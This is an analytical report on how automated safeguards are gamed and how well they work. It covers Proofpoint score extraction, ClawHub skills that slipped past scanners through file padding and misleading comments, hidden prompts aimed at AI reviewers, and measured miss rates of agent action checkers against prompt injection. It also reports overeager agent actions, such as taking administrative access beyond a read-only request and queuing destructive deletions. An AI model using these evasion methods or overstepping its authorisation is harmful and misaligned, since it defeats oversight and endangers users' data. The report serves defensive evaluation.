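An email filter should be harder for outsiders to study than an antivirus product, which they can take apart on their own computers. But Proofpoint Email Protection wrote spam scores into the header of each message, the block of technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Outsiders could get these headers by writing to an address that didn't exist, because a mail server behind the filter could bounce the message back with the scores attached.

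Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code that trains a copy of Proofpoint's email-scoring model on a collection of scored emails. MITRE, which runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as CVE-2019-20634 and records that an attacker can use insights from the copy to write emails that get better scores. *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in the AI vulnerability database AVID, reports that the live system failed to detect the researchers' malicious emails. MITRE's record lists a low severity score, 3.7 out of 10, and no success rate.

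Visible scores make a filter much easier to game, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a filter adds up points for each word, and a high total means a harmless email. If an email scores 40, and the same email with the word "minutes" added scores 46, the sender knows that this word is worth 6 points. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the sender can learn the whole model from 1,001 test emails, then work out the best wording in private. A sender who learns only whether each email arrived gets one yes or no per test, and needs many more tests to learn as much. Real filters are not simple sums, so a copy trained on examples is only approximate, but it can still be good enough to show which words help.

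Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) defends the company by saying that the copied number was an interim score, which the product did not use directly to block spam. It adds that the vast majority of customers also had a second engine, which updated in real time and separately for each recipient, and that Proofpoint changed its spam rules every five minutes. It also says that the copied engine handled only spam, while other tools handled viruses and malware.

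This partly answers the finding, because a copy of one engine leaves out the rest of the filter, and an engine that keeps changing for each recipient is hard to copy from old scores. But Proofpoint lists every version of Email Protection as affected, and "the vast majority" leaves some customers without the second engine. Proofpoint gives no figure for how many of the crafted emails that engine would have stopped. The restriction to spam also offers limited reassurance, since an email asking a clerk to change a supplier's bank details contains no virus to detect.

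Being one input to a composite score protects a filter only if the other inputs can outvote the one that the attacker controls. Suppose a filter averages two spam scores and blocks anything above 0.5. An email with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 averages 0.8, and the filter blocks it. If the sender uses a copy of the first engine to bring its score down to 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the email arrives. The second engine would have had to give it more than 0.9 to block it alone. (The numbers are invented, and Proofpoint's engines may combine quite differently.)

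Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses, which stops the bounces. It also let them leave the scores out of the headers, and said this does not affect how well the product works.

### A marketplace that approved skills automatically

OpenClaw is an AI agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer. Users extend it with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells the agent how to do a task. A malicious skill can do whatever the agent can do, including reading the user's passwords.

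After a wave of such skills in early 2026, ClawHub added automatic screening. A language model at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, reads each new skill and gives a verdict. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub automatically approves a "benign" skill, puts a warning on a "suspicious" one and blocks downloads of a "malicious" one. A second scanner, ClawScan, gives a verdict with a confidence of high, medium or low. The verdict triggers the action whatever the stated confidence, so this is not quite a threshold gate on a confidence score. But it has the same weakness, because an attacker who can get the right verdict can publish a skill without human approval.

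Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that the security firm got an openly malicious skill past both scanners, ClawScan and VirusTotal, on its first attempt. Its researchers put the harmful code so far down a long file that ClawScan cut the file off before reaching it, and its verdict therefore covered only part of what a user would install. VirusTotal's model also missed the code.

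Another of the firm's skills, which it tested on other scanners, contained no hidden code. It redirected the user's software downloads to an address that an attacker could control, and comments in the file described this as a normal company setting. A scanner from Cisco rated the change low severity and the skill safe. Trail of Bits also found a genuine skill from Anthropic with code that looks at least as suspicious and an honest explanation for it. A scanner that checks only the file cannot distinguish an honest explanation from a false one, so it needs outside evidence, such as who published the skill.

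Criminals were using similar methods. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two delivered software that steals data from Macs, and two were schemes to make money from the agents' users or from other investors. The fifth, "omnicogg", had its harmful command in a file padded to about 22 megabytes, more than many scanners will read.

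*Anatomy of a Deception* (Cohen, 2026) had already described omnicogg in March, when it had over 5,000 downloads. The command ran only if the user or the agent followed the set-up instructions, so not every download necessarily infected a computer. ClawHub's scanner rated the skill a medium risk at the time because of the account permissions it requested. It was still available in mid-May, and Unit 42 saw an overall pass on its audit page. OpenClaw removed all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

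The same screening also caught a prolific publisher. VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 of its skills and judged every one malicious. A scanner that stops publishers like this is worth having even if a more careful attacker can get past it.

### Hidden text for AI reviewers

A better-known recent example comes from scientific publishing, but the evidence that anyone gained from it is weaker. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive, some in white text. One author planned to withdraw their paper, and another defended the practice.

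Hidden text does affect real reviews. In 2026 ICML, a large machine-learning conference, put hidden instructions into submissions to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 506 reviewers had broken rules they had agreed to, and that ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. The true number of violations may well be higher, because ICML says the method is not hard to circumvent. ICML designed the instructions to make AI use detectable, not to raise scores, so its result doesn't show whether the 18 manuscripts got better scores.

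### What the attackers could see

| Case | What the attacker could see | What the score or verdict controlled | What stood behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance | Exact scores and the scoring function itself | Whether antivirus software blocked a file | Other components, which did not stop the files in Skylight Cyber's tests |
| Proofpoint | An interim score in message headers | Part of a decision about spam | A second engine, for most customers |
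| ClawHub | A verdict, a confidence level and reasons | Whether users could download a skill, and with what warning | Daily rescans and the user's own judgement |

The last column matters most for the damage. ClawHub's rescans could help when VirusTotal had added detection for a new threat, but a scanner that skips the end of a long file will skip it on every rescan. Omnicogg stayed available for more than two months after Cohen's report. Its file was large enough to crash a web browser, which made it hard for users to inspect it themselves.

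Showing scores to outsiders makes attacks easier, but the three companies faced different choices. Cylance couldn't keep its model secret because the model was installed on customers' computers. Proofpoint could have left out its scores and lost little. ClawHub faces a dilemma, because the details it publishes also help users decide what to trust and help honest publishers dispute false alarms. A ClawHub (2026) page from February shows the verdict on a skill, ClawScan's "high" confidence, the name of the model and a summary of its reasons. OpenClaw also made scanning software public so that outsiders could improve it (*ClawScan*, 2026). This argument has some support, since Trail of Bits sent Cisco improvements to its open scanner as part of the same research.

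But someone who has a copy of a scanner can test a hundred failing versions in private and submit only the one that passes. The marketplace then receives one attempt, so limits on resubmission don't help. Trail of Bits spent a few hours of trial and error on the skill with the false explanation, and says the unchanging scanner made this easy. Keeping the scanner secret would not have been enough either, because padding a file is an old trick that works on many scanners even if the attacker doesn't know their scores.

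### How often this happens

Nobody knows how often confidence scores are gamed in deployed products. Researchers publish the attacks that work, but criminals rarely disclose their successes. CERT/CC describes what attackers could do to Cylance's product but reports no case of anyone doing it. Unit 42 found five unblocked skills but doesn't say how many it examined, so we can't calculate a rate. It also sells protection against the threats it describes, which is a reason for some caution about how much it emphasises them, but not for doubting that the five skills existed.

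*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, is the largest dataset, with ClawScan's verdicts on 67,453 skills collected at the end of May 2026. ClawScan had called 206 of them malicious (0.3%), 25,504 suspicious and 41,743 clean, and it stated high confidence in 87.1% of its verdicts. The release contains no human labels, so it can't be used to measure how accurate those verdicts were. An earlier outside audit had found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%, and the security company Bitdefender estimated about 17% in the first weeks. ClawHub has removed many skills since then, so the drop to 0.3% could reflect a cleaner marketplace, a scanner that misses many malicious skills, or both.

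ClawScan's miss rate depends on how many of the "clean" skills are malicious. If 0.1% are, it missed 42 and caught 206, a miss rate of 17%. If 1% are, it missed 417, and the miss rate is 67%. Both calculations exclude the "suspicious" skills. The published verdicts are compatible with either figure. If people checked 300 randomly chosen "clean" skills and found none malicious, they could be about 95% confident that the malicious share is below 1%, but ruling out 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks. Koc and colleagues suggest a human-checked subset that concentrates on disputed cases. That would help improve the scanners, but it could miss successful gaming, because every scanner may have passed the gamed skill.

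## Tests of automatic checks on an agent's actions

ClawHub's scanners check a skill before anyone installs it. A company can also add a check later, between an agent's decision to act and the action. This check doesn't have to use the agent's confidence score, which is high for most actions the agent proposes.

### Rules, records and action checkers

The simplest check is a fixed rule. A deny rule might forbid the invoice agent to pay more than €50,000, and an allow rule might let it read invoices and look up suppliers without asking anyone. A fixed rule gives the same result however persuasive the invoice is. But somebody has to foresee each danger to write a rule against it, and the doctored invoice breaks neither rule because its amount is in the usual range.

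The software would stop this fraud if, before any payment, it compared the account number on the invoice with the one in the company's own supplier records. The numbers differ, so it would block the payment even though the agent's confidence score is 99%. This works only while the fraudster can't change those records, so a new account number needs its own check, such as a call to the supplier's phone number already on file.

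Other questions can't be answered with a list or a lookup. When a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches", no record shows whether the user also meant the copies on a shared server. Designers give such questions to an action checker, usually a second language model. It can interpret a vague request, but it can make mistakes, and an attacker can try to deceive it.

### How Claude Code's auto mode screens an action

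In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before running commands or changing files. Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, replaces most of these requests with automatic checks. Anthropic made it the default for several subscription plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283.

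The screening begins before the agent proposes anything, when a separate program scans whatever the agent's tools bring back, such as files, web pages and command output. If some of the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the agent still receives it, but the program attaches a warning to treat the text as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

Fixed rules check each proposed action first. They approve actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and some routine work inside the project that version control can usually undo. Users can add their own allow rules, but auto mode sets aside any that are broad enough to let the agent run any code. Anthropic concedes that its list of these overly broad rules will always be incomplete. The safeguards also need protection from the material the agent works on. The *Handbook* notes that a project's settings files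 can't switch auto mode on, so a downloaded project can't determine how closely its user's agent is checked.

Everything else goes to the action checker, which in March was Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6. It has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as irreversible deletion, turning off logs, and sending data to a service the user never named. It also has a list of trusted places, which by default contains only the code repository the user is working in. A company can add its own servers to the list.

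The checker works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without written reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this stage. If an action is flagged, the checker looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides, so only a few actions go through the slow and expensive stage.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations because an agent that has wrongly justified an action to itself could also persuade the checker to allow it, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Auto mode also removes the results of the agent's tools, because injected instructions arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the company's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to do it. The checker never reads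 the file, but it can still see that the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent anywhere.

The checker doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool results, so if the agent tries to cancel a job by a number the user never mentioned, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to prompt injection. In tests on Anthropic's own cases, including the agent's messages and the tool results made the checker worse at catching actions that went too far. Showing it only the proposed actions produced the fewest misses, but the checker then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

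An agent can also hand part of its work to a second agent, which treats the first agent's instructions as the user's. The checker therefore judges the task at the handover, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. It also reviews the second agent's actions at the end, in case that agent read something that hijacked it.

If the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decision to a person.

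### Error rates and the base rate

Anthropic's March figures come from three sets of actions:

| Test set | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | 6.6% misses | 17% misses |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% misses | 5.7% misses |

An overeager action is an attempt by the agent to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. Stage two reviews only what stage one has flagged, so it can cancel alarms but not raise new ones. It cancelled about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct alarms on overeager actions.

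The 17% miss rate is the most informative of these figures and also the least certain. It is based on 9 misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. (No whole number of actions out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over several runs.) The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for the checker to catch as well as for people.

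Anthropic examined the misses and found that the checker had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a set of proposed code changes, and the checker would treat this as consent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but every fix it found caused more problems than it solved.

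How much a single alarm means depends on how often the agent does something dangerous. Suppose that 5 of its 10,000 actions are dangerous. The 9,995 harmless ones produce about 40 false alarms, at a rate of 0.4%. The 5 dangerous ones produce about 4 correct alarms, and about 1 of them runs:

$$\frac{5 \times 0.83}{5 \times 0.83 + 9{,}995 \times 0.004} \approx \frac{4}{44} \approx 9\%$$

So about nine in ten alarms are false, although the checker stops only 0.4% of harmless actions. With stage one alone, there would be about 850 false alarms and 5 correct ones. A person who had to examine every alarm would soon learn to expect false ones. Auto mode avoids much of this problem by returning most alarms to the agent, which usually only has to try again if the alarm is false.

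The same arithmetic applies to customer reports, where the number of blocks doesn't measure how many were right. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cited the company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, as evidence that the checker is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce a block in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 harmless actions.

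Individual cases provide better evidence. In two of Anthropic's own sessions, the checker blocked the agent's actions. In one, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. In the other, the agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand machines' worth of software, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

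### The tests of August 2026

Anthropic's August post contains newer results from two outside organisations. Anthropic arranged both tests and published the results to support a product decision it had already made. The results may still be correct, but Anthropic chose what to test and what to report.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and measured how many the checker missed. It then gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checker more information. For instance, the checker now receives information on whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code to it, and whether unsaved work exists before the agent runs a command that could discard it. This lets it check an action's target against a record, which is the kind of check the invoice agent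 needed.

When Apollo tested again, the overall miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%. Part of that improvement came from attacks that Anthropic had already seen. On a set of attacks that Apollo had kept back, the checker caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, which would mean that most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, and warns that the 7% isn't the miss rate on ordinary work. In a separate study of 1,053 paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands that the researchers had planted.

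Anthropic has also added "hard denies", actions that the checker should never approve even when the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule is sensible because the checker no longer has to judge whether the user consented, which caused most of the earlier misses, but a model still has to recognise that an action falls under the rule.

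The second test covered prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have had an irreversible result, such as stolen data or a fraudulent payment. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

If an attack fails in one run of a scenario because the model detects the trick, it will probably fail in the other nine for the same reason, so the ten runs are not independent attempts. Zero successes in 720 runs is therefore weaker evidence than zero successes in 720 independent attempts. The latter would give 95% confidence that the true success rate was below 0.42%, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no successes.

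Suppose that 3% of all possible scenarios always work and the other 97% never do. A test with 72 scenarios then has an 11% chance of including none that work, since $0.97^{72} = 0.11$. Running each scenario ten times, or a thousand times, doesn't change that 11%. In general, if $\rho$ measures how closely the runs of one scenario agree (0 for not at all, 1 for always), the 720 runs are worth about

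$$\frac{720}{1 + 9\rho}$$

independent attempts:

| Agreement between runs, $\rho$ | Equivalent independent attempts | Highest success rate compatible with zero successes (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The result therefore supports a limit between 0.4% and 4.1%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the same issue in OpenAI's own evaluations. It warns that a common way of computing confidence intervals reflects only the variation between attempts at one problem, and can give intervals that are too narrow when success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

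Even the 4.1% applies only to attacks like these 72. Trajectory Labs' attacks had been optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then used unchanged on the newer ones. An attacker who can experiment on the target system is in a stronger position, as Skylight Cyber was when it could score files on its own computer.

The test also provides little evidence about auto mode in particular. Without permission checks, the average success rate against the same generation of models was 0.09%, which would be 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced the full set. The models resisted nearly every attempt on their own, so the checks had almost nothing left to stop. Anthropic says the results are better read as a measurement of the underlying model than of a complete set of safeguards.

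Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, was impressed but wanted more independent confirmation. He accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. His main worry was prompt injection. For example, he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would protect against an outside software package whose instructions lead the agent to run malicious code. Later that month, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Rehberger reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four of five runs, a very small sample.

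### An independent test with ambiguous tasks

Auto mode's worst result comes from a study done outside Anthropic. Ji, Li and colleagues published *Measuring the Permission Gate* in April 2026 and describe it as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the instruction leaves open which objects it covers, how many, or how risky the operation is. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

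Part of the gap between 17% and 81% arises because the checker never evaluated 36.8% of the 253 actions, which were of kinds that auto mode approves by rule. Of the 160 actions it did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones.

A summary of the test, Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gives the overall counts, which agree with Ji and colleagues' percentages. Together they make it possible to separate the two causes:

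| | Dangerous actions | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by rule, without the checker | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Judged by the checker | 91 | 64 | 70% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81% |

Most of the 64-percentage-point difference between Anthropic's figure and this one comes from the choice of tasks. The gap in coverage accounts for about 11 points, since the overall miss rate would have been 70% if the checker had judged all 142 and missed them at the same rate as those it did judge.

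A person had recognised each of Anthropic's 52 actions as going too far. Ji and colleagues designed their tasks so that the boundary was unclear, and Anthropic itself says that the checker judges consent badly. Ji and colleagues say that the two figures reflect different workloads and don't contradict each other. The labels may matter too, because according to the summary another Anthropic model decided which actions were dangerous, with some human verification, and reasonable people might draw the line elsewhere in ambiguous cases.

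A more worrying result than the 81% is that the checker's alarms did not distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones on these tasks. It flagged 27 of the 91 dangerous actions it judged (30%) and 22 of the 69 harmless ones (32%). The summary reports that false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8% when the surroundings were riskier, so the checker may have been reacting to how alarming an action looked rather than to whether the user had authorised it.

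It isn't clear how common such tasks are in practice. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, bases its 69 families of vague instructions on publicly documented incidents and official documentation, so they have some connection to real mishaps. But the incidents show only that vague instructions sometimes lead to harm, not how often. If a quarter of an agent's dangerous actions arose in situations like Ji and colleagues', and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the overall miss rate would be 33%. The April test also predates the August changes, some of which give the checker information it previously lacked.

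### Showing the checker what an action does

A more basic problem for a checker that reads only the command is that the same command can have different effects. A command to clean up and rebuild a software project may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file in the project. As with the forged bank letter, no rule that uses only the text can separate the two cases.

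In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a remedy called Caper, which they tested in October. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and which network connections it attempted. The checker gets a short report of these effects. Caper keeps the changes if the checker approves and restores the earlier state if it refuses.

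Wu and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode on two sets of tasks. The first has 682 tasks that can lead to harm, such as deleted data or a weakened security setting. The second has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked for does something harmful internally. For auto mode, they ran the official Claude Code program but used other companies' models as the agent and the checker, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic ships.

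| Harmful outcomes | 682 tasks | 102 tasks with hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Rule-based checker (CARE) | 15.0% | 69.6% |
| Auto mode, substitute models | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code, same models | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The rule-based checker, which uses a language model for cases its rules can't settle, did about as well as auto mode on the first set. Both usually failed to stop the hidden harm. Replacing auto mode's checker with Caper, while keeping the same agent and judge model, reduced harm on the second set from 62.7% to 6.9%.

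The checker achieved this improvement without blocking more harmless commands. Every task in the second set has a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. In Wu and colleagues' own test program, the checker blocked 61.8% of the twins when it saw only the conversation and the command, and 1.0% when it also saw the effects. Asking the checker to predict the effects reduced harm about as much as observing them did, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins, because it could predict harm in either case and needed to observe the effects to rule it out.

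Wu and colleagues built the second set around the weakness that Caper addresses, so the gain there doesn't show how much Caper would help in everyday work. Neither set includes an attacker who knows about Caper and adapts to it, for example with a program that behaves well while observed. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a bank transfer, which is why it cuts off the network. The invoice software could show a checker the amount and the account before sending a payment, but the preview wouldn't reveal whose account it is.

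### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more heavily on a fixed boundary. By default it works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain folders and run local commands but can't use the network. Any action outside these limits requires approval. Since April 2026, a feature called Auto-review has let a second agent give that approval in place of the user.

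*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so users got 3 requests instead of 720.

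OpenAI made a different choice from Anthropic about what the reviewer may read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer normally sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the results of the agent's tools, but never the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. It can therefore find out where a job number came from, which Anthropic's checker can't, but injected text can also reach it. In Anthropic's test, its checker caught fewer overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and the tool results, but that doesn't show how OpenAI's reviewer would perform without them.

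OpenAI's own tests of the reviewer use synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the prompt injection figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious. OpenAI's miss rate of about 10% and Anthropic's 17% can't be used to rank the products, because only Anthropic took its cases from real sessions.

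The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. Since users approve nearly everything, some of its refusals may have been correct, so the other 0.9% isn't quite a false-alarm rate.

Trajectory Labs' test for Anthropic also included Codex, where the checker had many more attacks to stop. Attacks on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and no reviewer, and in 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, published these figures and notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the result. The test also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in either company's own browser tools.

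Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that people and programs attacking Auto-review on OpenAI's behalf found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They also acknowledge that it reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so harmful actions inside the sandbox go unreviewed. Auto mode has a similar gap, but in Codex the sandbox at least limits what an unreviewed action can affect. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tasks happen inside the project and would not have triggered a review.

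### How often ChatGPT agent asks first

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, uses a browser and other tools for tasks such as shopping and sending email. OpenAI trained it to ask the user before it completes an action with outside effects. This safeguard depends on the acting model, because no separate checker decides when to ask.

In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that required it. OpenAI considers this an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The rate was higher for critical actions, at 100.0% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, such as who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

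The 100% rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases. No failures in 50 independent cases would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and no failures in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%. The figures are also for a model from the same family as OpenAI's o3, so they may not hold for later agents.

More importantly, these tests measure how often the agent asks for confirmation when nobody is trying to stop it. The same document reports how the model alone, without OpenAI's other filters, handled malicious web pages in its visual browser. The model ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of cases, but resisted only 67% of the attacks that tried to make it fetch and send out private data. An attacker who controls the agent's next step may also be able to make it skip asking for confirmation. OpenAI has some protection against this outside the model,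 including a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, when the user stops watching. For payments, the bank's software could enforce confirmation by refusing any transfer that a person hasn't approved.

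## Experiments and usage data on human confirmation

Requiring a person to approve every bank transfer doesn't guarantee that the person will notice a wrong account number. Anthropic ran a large experiment to test how often people notice problems, and published it in August 2026 with its decision to make auto mode the default.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or refused permission requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

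Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%) and 910 approved it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

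Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If every command had needed approval from both a tester and auto mode, the two would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone. Some commands probably looked harmless to both the model and people, in which case both checks would have failed together.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the later group may also contain more careless people, because testers who don't read the requests reach the fiftieth sooner. Placing the dangerous request at random would help to separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this.

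With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger source of doubt. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may not have known which commands were normal, and real users might do better. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, which would make real users do worse.

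Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether 14% of people read every request or everyone reads 14% of them. If the first is true, a company could pick the careful people as reviewers. Anthropic also doesn't report how many ordinary requests the testers refused. Someone who refused one request in seven at random would catch about 14% of the dangerous ones without reading any. Real users refuse only about 3% of requests, so the testers probably didn't do this, but the published figures don't rule it out.

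Finally, Anthropic sells auto mode, the alternative to human confirmation, and the comparison favours it because model checkers handle clearly dangerous commands well. An earlier version of auto mode did much worse on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks. The exact gap between 13.6% and 89% is therefore unlikely to carry over to other work. But the main result, that most people approve a plainly dangerous command when it arrives among routine ones, would still hold after a fairly large correction.

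### Approval rates and flagged sessions

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate is weak evidence of how carefully users read the requests, because most requests are harmless. If 3% of requests deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Distinguishing careful reviewers from careless ones requires planted commands, as in the experiment.

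Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a far higher rate than for single commands. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since a user who rejects a plan may just want a different approach, whereas refusing a command holds up work the user has already asked for.

Many users also avoid confirmation requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request. For nearly all of them, the rule was broad enough to allow almost anything, such as any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, it attributes the problem to automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid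 answering hundreds of requests per session.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

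This may reflect who chose which mode and for what work. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so users or their administrators had selected it. Suppose that serious harm occurs in 8% of flagged sessions on production systems and 2% of all others, whatever the mode. If 72% of the manual sessions but only 7% of the auto mode sessions involve production systems, the overall rates are

$$0.72 \times 8\% + 0.28 \times 2\% = 6.3\%, \qquad 0.07 \times 8\% + 0.93 \times 2\% = 2.4\%$$

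These match Anthropic's two figures, even though the mode makes no difference in the example. The mix of work would have to differ a lot to produce the whole gap, but a smaller difference could produce part of it.

The comparison also depends on how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't publish. If they flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, then 6.3% and 2.4% correspond to about 6 and 7 harmful sessions per 10,000, and auto mode would be slightly worse.

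Selection could also work in the other direction. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. Developers who gave more independence also approved more actions without close review. If such people preferred auto mode, its users were the less careful group, and its lower harm rate understates its benefit. Comparing the same accounts before and after the August change of default would remove some of this uncertainty.

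### Deference, fading attention and rare dangers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for independent evidence. An experiment from October 2026 comes close to measuring it for coding agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six small programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in another two, with a comment explaining the problem, and had a silent fault that the checks missed in the remaining two. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

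The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the fault and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

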